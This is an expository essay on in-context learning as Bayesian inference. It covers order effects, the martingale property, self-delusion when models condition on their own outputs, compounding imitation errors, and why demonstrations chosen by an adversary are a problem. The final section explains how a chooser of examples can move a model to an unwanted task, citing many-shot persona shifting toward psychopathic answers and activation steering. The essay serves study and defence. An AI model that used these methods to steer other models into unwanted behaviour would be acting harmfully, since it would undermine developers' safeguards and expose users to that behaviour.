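# In-context learning when the evidence is ordered, adversarial or produced by the model itself

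## In-context learning as Bayesian inference, and what its guarantees assume

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. In-context learning is the model's ability to learn a task from its context without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output: instructions, examples, messages, results from tools, and the model's own earlier text. In-context learning became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. It surprised people because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of ordinary documents, not to learn from examples.

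A leading explanation of in-context learning is that the model does something close to Bayesian inference, using the examples as evidence about what the task is and basing its prediction on that. Much of this explanation's appeal comes from the mathematical guarantees of Bayesian inference, but these usually assume that the order of the examples carries no information and that the examples come from an honest outside source. The working record of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) often violates both assumptions.

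### A prompt with three lines

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates in-context learning with a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". The two finished lines are demonstrations, or examples of the task, and they rule out continuations such as "a physicist" that would fit the third line on its own.

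Their explanation starts from the training text. Documents hang together: a Wikipedia biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a page of questions and answers keeps alternating between the two. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what sort of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues represent this with a latent task (their word is "concept"), an unobserved variable that governs how the whole document unfolds. The prior is the probability of each latent task before the model has read any demonstration, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The prediction is then the posterior predictive, an average over tasks:

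p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt) d(task)

The integral weights each task's prediction by how probable the task is given the prompt. If the lines about Einstein and Gandhi put nearly all the posterior on "name, then nationality", the average reduces to that task's prediction, "Polish". In a blog post on the theory, Stanford AI Lab describes this as "locating" a concept that the model already has.

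Why should training on next words produce a network that computes this? Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, review the standard argument. Write w(τ) for the prior probability of task τ, and τ(x) for the probability that task τ gives to a whole sequence x. If the training sequences come from tasks drawn according to w, their overall distribution is a mixture:

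ξ(x) = Σ w(τ) τ(x), summing over all tasks τ

Training minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. Averaged over the training distribution, the log loss of any predictor ρ exceeds that of the mixture ξ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from ξ, which is never negative and is zero only when ρ and ξ are the same. So the mixture is the unique best predictor, and its next-step predictions are exactly posterior predictives. A real network matches the mixture only if it can represent it and training finds it, and neither condition follows from this argument.

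### Exchangeable data and a coin

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability is the same in every order. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is distributed as if a latent parameter were drawn once and each item were then drawn independently from the distribution set by that parameter. So anyone who thinks order is irrelevant is committed to acting as if there were a latent task with a prior over it.

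The theorem applies to units that can be reordered without changing their joint probability. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) expect exchangeability between question-and-answer pairs or documents, but not between tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a model reads text. For example, one can swap the Einstein and Gandhi lines, but not shuffle the words within them.

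A coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and the prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Ten flips give seven heads. Any particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Averaged over the prior, each of the 120 possible orders has probability 1/1320. The posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 67%, whether the tails came first, last or scattered among the heads.

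Calling a model Bayesian can imply at least three different guarantees: that its predictions don't depend on the order of the evidence, that it converges on the true task, and that its log loss stays within a fixed distance of the best task's. These guarantees require quite different assumptions, and it is easy to establish one and then rely on another.

### Ignoring order, and the martingale property

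If a model treats its data as exchangeable, its predictions ignore the order of the demonstrations. They also have the martingale property: the model's prediction stays the same on average after it adds its own simulated data to the context. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define it by requiring, for all n and k and any data z₁…zₙ already seen,

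p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁…zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁…zₙ)

The forecast for the next item equals the forecast for a later item, averaged over the possible values of the unseen items in between.

The coin example meets this condition. Suppose the model generates an eleventh flip. With probability 8/12 the flip is heads, and the model's forecast of heads on the next flip rises to 9/13. With probability 4/12 it is tails, and the forecast falls to 8/13. The average forecast is (8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 104/156, which equals the original forecast of 8/12.

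Falck and colleagues explain why this matters with a clinical trial of 100 patients, half of whose results are in. The company asks a language model to fill in the other 50, many times over, and decides from the averages whether to go on. If filling in patients 52 to 100 shifts the model's average forecast for patient 51, the model has obtained information from nowhere. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. (The property is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient, so a model can pass this test and still care about order.)

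Whether predictions are order-invariant depends on the model, so one can test for it without knowing the right answer. The usual transformer design does not enforce order invariance, since the model normally receives each token's position as an input. Falck and colleagues measured violations of the martingale property in models up to GPT-4. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, counts order effects in real transformers as deviations from the ideal predictor, not as violations of the exchangeability assumption, which concerns how the data arose. This is a reasonable way to define an ideal, but one cannot predict from the ideal alone how a given model will treat a reshuffled prompt.

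### Converging on the true task

With enough demonstrations, the posterior should concentrate on the task that produced them. This requires the demonstrations to come from a task that the prior covers and to distinguish that task from the alternatives.

Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts. A prompt is unusual text because it can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography would not do, and every such join between demonstrations adds noise to the inference. The prediction still approaches the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows if, for every rival task, the evidence inside each demonstration, summed over its tokens, exceeds the error that the joins introduce. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence per join.

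Xie and colleagues also tested the theory on a small artificial language with five latent tasks and about ten million tokens of training text. Networks trained on it performed better when prompts contained more demonstrations or longer ones. Extra demonstrations had no effect when the training text covered only a single latent task, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five tasks outside the training family.

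The result does not depend on the artificial language. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* proves for sequences in general that a Bayesian mixture's predictions converge to those of the true source if the mixture includes that source.

Without the proviso, the posterior can become confident in a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the prior gives even odds to two coins, which land heads with probability 0.7 and 0.9, and the actual coin is fair. After ten heads and ten tails, the posterior favours the 0.7 coin by about 4,800 to 1, and more flips strengthen that wrong conclusion.

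Nobody can list the latent tasks in web-scale text, so it is hard to check whether a large model's prior covers a given task. The Stanford AI Lab post mentions an experiment in which GPT-3 learned, almost perfectly, a deliberately unnatural mapping from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a task may be a combination of parts (copying, swapping, relabelling), so that the prior covers combinations that no document contained. This could well be right, but it makes the account harder to refute, because after any success one can say that the prior must have covered the task.

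### The log-loss bound

The remaining guarantee needs almost nothing. Take any sequence x and any task τ in the mixture.

ξ(x) ≥ w(τ) τ(x), because ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms and this is one of them.

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log τ(x) + log(1/w(τ)), by taking minus the logarithm of both sides.

The mixture's total log loss on x exceeds that of any task in it by at most log(1/p), where p is that task's prior probability. The proof does not assume that x is drawn from any probability distribution, so the bound holds for every order of the items, whether they come from an honest source, an adversary who picks each item after seeing the last prediction, or the model itself.

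For example, a mixture might give equal prior weight to eleven coins, with biases 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Its total log loss can exceed the best coin's by at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, however many flips there are. On the ten flips above, it exceeds the 0.7 coin's by 1.7 bits.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, state the same bound for in-context learning. For a perfectly pretrained model, the average excess loss after t demonstrations is at most log(1/prior of the task)/t, if the task behind the prompt is also the one that fits it best. They make no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The tasks also don't have to be theories of the data. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) treats the Bayesian rule as a way to combine the advice of experts, who need not follow any prediction strategy.

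The bound applies even to a messy transcript, but it limits only log loss, so a mixture can satisfy it by accurately predicting wrong answers. Suppose a context contains fifty sums, each with an answer that is one too high, and the prior gives the task "add, then add one" a weight of one in a million. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that task's by at most 20 bits, however long the context gets. After that, the mixture predicts as well as the task does, so it confidently gives the user more wrong sums.

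The guarantee also does not cover actions. A model that writes commands instead of forecasts must predict what those commands will do, and log loss does not measure how well it does so. Because the bound applies to total loss, it does not limit the loss at any single step. A sequence can follow a pattern for a thousand items and then break it at the moment that matters, and the bound allows a large loss there as long as the rival tasks incur nearly as much loss overall.

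The two-line proof establishes the bound only for the mixture ξ itself, which a trained network approximates. Training brings the network close to ξ on average over the training text, but constrains it very little in contexts that almost never occur there, so the approximation is likely to be worst in those contexts. An adversary's prompt, or the four-hundredth step of an agent's run, may well be one of them.

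### Bayes' rule does not need exchangeability

When data are exchangeable, order effects can reasonably be taken as proof that a model is not Bayesian. This does not hold in general, because Bayes' rule works for any joint distribution over sequences, including those in which order matters.

The correct forecast for the ten flips changes if someone may have swapped the coin partway through. Suppose there is an even chance of one swap, equally likely at any of the nine gaps between flips, and the new coin's bias is again uniform. If the seven heads came first and the three tails last, the probability of heads on the next flip is now about 31%. If the tails came first, it is about 84%. Without a possible swap, it was 67% for every order. The counts and Bayes' rule are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the new assumption about how the data arose.

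Networks can learn this kind of inference too. Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on streams of zeros and ones whose bias changed at unmarked points. An exact Bayesian algorithm for such streams weighs many hypotheses about where the changes occurred. On 10,000 sequences of 256 symbols, a recurrent network trained on the same kind of data matched that algorithm's performance. Xie and colleagues' training documents come from hidden Markov models, in which each token depends on a hidden state that can change from step to step, so their analysis doesn't assume exchangeable tokens either.

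Bayes' rule requires a correct account of where the data came from. Exchangeability is one possible account. It suits demonstrations drawn at random and listed in no particular order, but it is a poor description of most other things a model reads.

### What the October 2025 theory proves

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a paper first posted in October 2025, turn the exchangeable case into a theory for finite amounts of data. In their set-up a prompt arises as follows: draw one of a finite number of task types (linear regression, say), draw a particular function of that type, then draw inputs independently and attach to each the function's value plus noise. Under squared error, the expected error of any predictor splits into two parts:

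expected error = Bayes Gap + Posterior Variance

The Bayes Gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor. Posterior Variance is the error that even the ideal predictor makes, because a few examples do not fully determine the function.

They prove an upper bound on the Bayes Gap that shrinks as the number of training prompts and the length of each prompt grow. The bound covers only a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention and so cannot use their order. For Posterior Variance, which does not depend on the architecture, they prove that the probability left on wrong task types falls exponentially with the number of examples. The remaining variance is at most the worst-case error of the best method for the true type. The proof requires that each new example is, on average, evidence against every wrong type.

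The experiments used a more ordinary GPT-2-style transformer, but without position inputs. About three examples were often enough to identify the task type. In a harder test with three task types, the exact posterior at the lowest noise level still had 6.7% of its weight on the wrong types after three examples, and 0.1% after five.

The theorems prove less than the title suggests. They show that the ideal predictor in this setting is Bayesian and that a simplified network can approach it when new prompts come from the same distribution as its training prompts, with some allowance for a shift in the inputs. They do not show that a commercial language model reading a real conversation is Bayesian, so they do not contradict Falck and colleagues, who tested general-purpose models and concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis was false for them.

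In the appendix, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that averaging a predictor over all orders of its examples never raises its expected error. They then name two exceptions, noting that order may carry information when someone chooses inputs adaptively, based on earlier results, or when the distribution drifts within the prompt.

Adaptive choice of inputs is a more serious problem when the chooser knows the task. If the chooser knows only the examples so far, the probability of each pick is the same under every task, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the posterior still depends only on the set of examples. Convergence may slow down, since the chosen inputs may be uninformative. If the chooser knows the task, the pick is itself evidence about the task, and a model that treats the inputs as random draws will misinterpret it.

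### Three ways in which real contexts depart

The contexts of deployed models depart from the exchangeable case in at least three ways. The most obvious is that order matters. "The tests fail" followed by "the tests pass" describes a different situation from the same two lines reversed, and a predictor that ignored order would be useless on an agent's transcript. Bayes' rule still applies if the model has learned how such records unfold. But order invariance is no longer a standard of good behaviour, so a change in the prediction after a reshuffle is no longer a sign of error.

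Deliberately chosen examples also break the assumption that examples are drawn at random from the task. A teacher picks demonstrations to make a point, and an attacker picks them to move the model towards some behaviour. The posterior can then concentrate on the task that the chooser wanted the model to infer, and convergence on the true task fails unless the prior also allows for examples chosen in this way.

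The remaining departure is text that the model produced itself, which can be much of the context in a long agent run. Such text carries no new information about the outside world, for causal reasons that need a separate argument, but a model that treats it as ordinary data will still update on it. The martingale property limits the damage only on average. If the coin model above repeatedly generates flips and conditions on them, its forecast averages 8/12 over many runs, but in each run it settles on a different value, typically about 13 percentage points from where it started, and the model becomes steadily more certain of that value. The log-loss bound still holds because the model predicts its own flips very well.

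## Theory: why a model's own outputs are not evidence

A model that predicts other people's actions can learn from them. If a driver brakes, there is probably something on the road, and a good predictor will raise the probability of an obstacle even if it can't see the road. If the model instead drives by sampling from its own predictions of what the driver would do, it will sometimes brake by chance. The same update will then raise the probability of an obstacle, although nobody has seen one. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and trace it to a confusion between two ways of using an action in a probability calculation.

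### The prize and the frog

Their minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the records leave out the arrangement. Here θ is the arrangement, which plays the part of the latent task, a is the opened box, and o is its contents.

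The model assigns the correct probabilities when it predicts the expert. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Suppose the model now has to choose for itself. It samples from its prediction of the expert, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If it conditions on that choice as it did on the expert's, then

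P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Box 2 would have made the model equally certain. The true chance of a prize is ½, so in half of all runs the result is a frog, to which the model had assigned a probability of zero.

### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on an event treats it as evidence about its causes. Intervening means bringing the event about, so it is not evidence of what would normally have caused it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a farmer's sprinkler, which normally runs for longer or shorter depending on the season. A farmer who finds that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, but learns nothing about it by setting the sprinkler to ten minutes.

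The rule for calculating an intervention, written do(a), is simple. Write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on its direct causes. Then delete the factor for the variable that one has set. For the boxes the product is P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a), and the middle factor has to go. The probability of each arrangement therefore stays at ½, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

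The same deletion separates the two posteriors once the model has seen what is in the box (∝ means "proportional to"):

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The last factor remains in both, so a model that intervenes still learns from the effects of its actions. For example, if it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can determine where the prize is.

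Ortega and colleagues also apply this to text. Suppose a user writes the first and third words of a sequence and the model writes the second. The latent task now stands for whatever human writers knew or intended that the model can't see. The posterior has to keep the factors for the user's words and drop the factor for the model's word. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually looked at the paper, so once the guess is part of the model's input, the model may treat Maxwell's authorship as established and build on it.

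The deletion removes only what an action would reveal about its causes, so an agent that has deleted a file can still rightly infer from its own command that the file is gone. The argument also requires that the model chose its action using only what is still in the context. If the software running an agent has cut off the start of a long transcript, the remaining actions may well be evidence about the instructions that were removed.

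### An expert who is right 80% of the time

The delusion is complete after one step if the expert is infallible, but it builds gradually if the expert is fallible. Suppose the expert chooses the right box 80% of the time, and the model picks repeatedly without seeing the contents. Each time the model picks box 1 and conditions on that pick, the odds in favour of box 1 grow by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The probability that box 1 is right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.941, and after three identical picks to 64/65, or about 0.985. The model has received no outside data, so the probability would still be 0.5 if its picks were treated as interventions.

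Three identical picks happen in 52% of runs (0.8³ + 0.2³), compared with 25% for a fair coin, because each pick makes the next one more likely to match it.

In this example, the delusion makes the model hard to correct. Suppose that after the three picks, an outside report that is also right 80% of the time puts the prize in box 2. The probability the model assigns to box 1 falls from 0.985 to 0.941, when without the delusion it would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. Before the report arrives, the delusion doesn't make the model's choices worse, because the model has no information about the prize and would pick the right box half the time anyway.

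The latent variable can also be the type of author. Douglas and colleagues note that a model trained on many different agents learns to infer from an action which agent is acting. If 95% of the authors in the training data are careful and err on 1% of steps, while the rest are careless and err on 20%, a model that imitates a random author starts with an error rate of about 2%. After the model makes one error, conditioning on it raises the probability of a careless author to 51% and the error rate for the next step to 11%. A second error in a row raises the error rate to 19%. These updates follow Bayes' rule exactly, and they would be correct if an unknown human had written the text.

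### Why the martingale test misses this

A model can persuade itself in this way even if it has the martingale property, which means that adding its own simulated data leaves its average prediction unchanged. If the 80% example starts with a probability of 0.7 for box 1, the model picks box 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the probability of box 1 rises to 0.903. Otherwise it picks box 2, and the probability falls to 0.368. The average is still 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70.

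In each run, the model still becomes certain, as the coin model did when it generated its own flips. Sampling one action after another from a Bayesian mixture produces the same distribution of sequences as drawing a task once from the prior and letting an expert on that task act forever. A long enough sequence reveals which task was drawn. So the posterior converges on box 1 in 70% of runs and on box 2 in the other 30%, wherever the prize is.

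Statisticians use this behaviour in *predictive resampling*, which extends a data set many times with a model's own simulated data and takes the spread of the end points as the uncertainty. In the exchangeable case, the distribution of the end points is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, a result that *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces to an argument by Doob from 1949. *TabMGP* (2025) likewise describes the distribution of the limit as the prior before any data and the posterior afterwards. The method works because the statistician looks at all the runs together, whereas an agent has only one run and treats its end point as knowledge.

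An exactly Bayesian model would therefore pass the martingale test of Falck and colleagues and still show the full delusion, so passing the test doesn't indicate whether a model can safely condition on its own output.

### When the problem goes away

If the context fully identifies the task, an action provides no further information about it, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same result. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be close to this case, because the observations are rich enough to identify the task implicitly. A model is therefore less prone to delusion when a request is fully specified than when it is vague.

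Outside feedback can also correct the model, but only if it outweighs the false evidence. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. They computed the choices of two imitators exactly, without training a network, and show three runs of twenty pulls for each. The imitator that conditioned on its own pulls tended to repeat them and settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. The imitator that treated its own pulls as interventions was pulling mostly the best arm by the end of all three.

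The failures didn't help because the conditioning imitator's own pulls raised the odds of a bad arm by more than the failures lowered them. Each pull of a bad arm multiplies by 0.6/0.1 = 6 the odds that this arm, rather than any given rival, is the best. A failure to pay out divides those odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, so every failed pull doubles them. If the feedback were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, a failed pull would cut the odds to about a third of their previous value, and the imitator would soon switch to another arm.

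In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) mapped this boundary for a similar machine by varying the reliability of the expert and the feedback. A slight change in either could switch the conditioning learner from matching the expert to repeating its first, randomly chosen arm indefinitely, with a success rate of one in five after 2,000 steps. The learner was less likely to get stuck this way when the expert was less reliable, because each pull was then weaker evidence. The intervening learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

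### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

A factor can't be deleted directly from a network's posterior, so the correction has to come from training. Ortega and colleagues propose drawing a task and showing it to the expert but not to the model. When the next item is an observation, the model predicts it and receives the log loss on what actually occurred (the factual signal). When the next item is an action, the model predicts the expert's action, then samples its own, which is added to the history. The expert then states what it would have done at that point, and the model receives the log loss on that answer (the counterfactual signal). The expert's answer is never added to the history.

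They prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum in this way treats all its own past actions as interventions when it predicts the expert's action. The actions in these histories came from a model that couldn't see the task, so they carry no hidden information about it, and a model trained with ordinary log loss learns to ignore them.

However, the expert must be available during training and must know the hidden task. Recordings are not enough, because once the model samples an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the sampled action may come from a different task. More data doesn't help with this, and Ortega and colleagues left it as an open problem. Training on web text has the same problem because it uses only recordings.

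Ortega and colleagues did not test the proposal on a network, but others have tested similar methods. Swamy and colleagues show that the counterfactual signal matches an older imitation algorithm. They trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. In one task, the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the learner access to its last five time steps made it perform much worse if it was trained on recordings, but not if the expert corrected it during its own runs.

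Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on expert play in a padlock game with fifteen switches. Ten bits of the code were the same in every game. The other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The experts always opened the lock, so the model learned to expect success after its own guesses too. Douglas and colleagues then fine-tuned it on its own games, with failures labelled and no expert involved. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the model's forecast of success and the true rate, fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The share of games it solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Fine-tuning made the model's forecasts more accurate but could not supply the five bits that only the experts knew.

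### Errors that compound

Even a perfect predictor would be subject to self-delusion. Imperfect predictors also compound their own mistakes, a problem that researchers on imitation learning (learning to act from an expert's demonstrations) have studied since well before language models. A small mistake puts the learner in a situation the expert never encountered, where the demonstrations offer no guidance and more mistakes follow. In text generation, this problem is usually called exposure bias, because the model is trained only on correct preceding text but has to continue its own output when it is used.

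*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra loss that compounding errors can cause. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step, measured in situations that the expert reaches, and each wrong step adds a loss of at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T later steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the limit on the extra loss is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

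One cannot simply tighten the proof, either. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen that has an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. For the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes when the predictor reads its own earlier outputs.

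Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It first trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the data, and retrains on everything. After enough rounds of this, the total loss of the best policy found exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the training error on situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. But u may be as large as T when a mistake can't be undone, and then the guarantee is no better than before. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026)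 restates this improvement for agents built on language models.

DAgger and counterfactual teaching look almost the same in practice, since both use an expert's advice on the learner's own histories, but Ortega and colleagues point out that they address different faults. DAgger addresses errors in predicting the expert, so its benefit over plain imitation shrinks as those predictions become exact. Counterfactual teaching addresses the bias caused by a hidden task, which remains even with a larger network or more recordings.

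### The revised bound for log loss

For over a decade many researchers took the T² bound to mean that learning from recordings alone is fundamentally worse. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the analysis. "Behaviour cloning" is plain imitation of recorded demonstrations, and next-word training is an instance of it. They assume that the learner minimises log loss, that the expert's policy is among the policies the learner can represent, and that the expert is deterministic. With probability at least 1 − δ,

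shortfall in total reward ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N the number of policies under consideration and n the number of recorded runs. The number of steps does not appear. If each step can earn up to one point, then R = T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who start from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from a given number of recorded runs and bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert *anywhere* in a run. That chance is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The learner loses nothing in a run without a departure and at most R in a run with one.

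Under these assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better in every case. The result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, so that log N doesn't grow with the length of the run. It also weakens if the expert acts partly at random. With rewards at every step, learning may then take on the order of T² recorded runs, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

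In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not increase the learner's shortfall. Transformers that learned to close nested brackets did get worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's rule, which takes a more complex network to represent for longer sequences.

### How far the bounds carry over to language models

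Language models fit the formal setting well. A language model is a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token, and it trains on log loss with shared parameters. The assumption most in doubt is that the network can represent the source of its training text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens if it can't. Even when the best model available to the learner is very close to the truth, next-token training can select one whose error is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. They prove this for any objective that sums a per-token loss, including those used when the learner can query an expert. Another estimator avoids the problem in principle but is impractical to compute.

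Learning on one's own outputs regains a large advantage when demonstrations are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that should match a clean expert but sees only a corrupted version of it, as when a model learns long chains of reasoning from an imperfect teacher. The number of demonstrations the learner needs can grow exponentially with their length if it has only recordings, but a polynomial number is enough if the learner writes the text and the noisy teacher responds to it. Which bound applies to a given model therefore depends on how good its teacher was and how well the network can represent that teacher, and both are hard to measure for web text.

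Even the favourable bound does not rule out self-delusion. It guarantees that the learner's runs resemble the expert's, so the learner scores about as well if the score depends only on what is visible in the run. In the box problem, the model opens each box exactly as often as the expert does, half the time, but whether it gets the prize depends on the arrangement, which is not in the record. Similarly, a model can write text that is statistically indistinguishable from that of well-informed people and still be confidently wrong about the things they had looked up.

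### What this kind of theory cannot settle

The theory describes two calculations, and a trained network may carry out either, a mixture of the two, or neither. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token the model generated and the same token from another source as entirely different symbols. Chat formats come close to this by marking which turns are the model's own, so a network could learn to discount its earlier statements. Whether it has done so depends on its later training, much of which uses its own outputs, and can't be deduced from a theorem about an ideal predictor.

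The claim that a model's own text carries no new information also holds only for a predictor that has already extracted everything the context implies. Real networks do a limited amount of computation per token. When a model writes out the intermediate steps of a long multiplication, it gains no new information about the world, but it should still use those steps to compute the answer. A network that discounted all of its own text would lose this benefit, and the theory doesn't specify which text to discount.

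The imitation bounds have a different weakness, which is that they limit only the worst case. An error rate of one in a thousand is compatible with 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and with several, depending on how easily the model recovers from a mistake, which has to be measured in the model's own runs. It is also hard to identify the cause of a failure from the transcript. An agent that repeats a wrong claim for fifty steps may be treating the claim as evidence, may be doing badly because it never saw this kind of transcript in training, or may simply have learned a habit of copying. All three causes can produce the same transcript, but they would have different effects if someone changed only the wrong claim.

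## Theory and small trained models: what deliberately chosen examples can do

Someone who chooses the examples can lead a Bayesian learner to almost any task its prior covers, even if every example is true and the learner applies Bayes' rule correctly.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Take two latent tasks: the one the user or developer intended, and an unwanted one. The odds of the unwanted task are its probability divided by that of the intended task. If the examples are independent given the task, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by one factor per example:

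posterior odds = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The factor rᵢ is a likelihood ratio, the probability of example i under the unwanted task divided by its probability under the intended one.

Suppose the intended task is to list random whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the unwanted task is to list only the even ones. Every even number in that range is a valid example of the intended task, but it has probability 1/100 under the intended task and 1/50 under the unwanted one, so each even number shown doubles the odds of the unwanted task. If those odds start at one in a million, twenty even numbers multiply them by 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, which makes the two tasks about equally likely. Ten more bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the unwanted task.

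A developer might respond by training the model until the unwanted task starts out a thousand times less likely. If each example doubles the odds of that task, whoever chooses the examples needs only about ten more to make up the difference, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, reaching even odds takes log(1/prior odds)/log(r) examples, where r is the factor by which each example multiplies the odds.

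An honest source rarely causes this problem. If the numbers really are random draws from 1 to 100, the ratio is 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 1. By Ville's inequality, the product of the ratios then has at most a one in a million chance of ever reaching a million. The inequality doesn't apply to deliberately chosen numbers, because they aren't random draws. Wakayama and Suzuki's convergence proof doesn't apply either, because it allows for occasional misleading examples but not a context made up entirely of them.

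The log-loss guarantee still holds, and after seeing thirty even numbers the learner predicts the thirty-first very well. But it has inferred a task that only whoever chose the examples wanted.

### What a stronger prior buys

The figure of ten examples assumes that each example counts as much as the one before. In real models, later examples seem to count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the log odds of a behaviour after N examples as

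log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. The last term covers activation steering, which adds a vector of strength m to the model's internal activations. On this account, steering shifts the prior.

They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with up to 128 examples in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a psychopath or a moral nihilist might. The formula predicts a crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97, but the formula's constants had been fitted to the model's average behaviour on the same kinds of question.

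Diminishing returns help the defender somewhat. If α is ½ and 20 examples offset prior odds of one in a million, offsetting odds of one in a billion takes 45 examples, compared with 30 if every example counted equally. A long context can easily hold either number of examples.

A written description of a task can also act as a prior. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of such a description as the number of demonstrations that would improve predictions by the same amount. The setting is linear regression with d unknown coefficients, and a description has precision c if it leaves a variance of 1/c in each coefficient. If the learner knew little beforehand, a reliable description is worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations, or about 106 with five coefficients and a precision of 100. But if there is a 10% chance that the description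 concerns the wrong task, its value before any demonstrations are seen falls to 4.7 demonstrations, and extra precision barely raises it.

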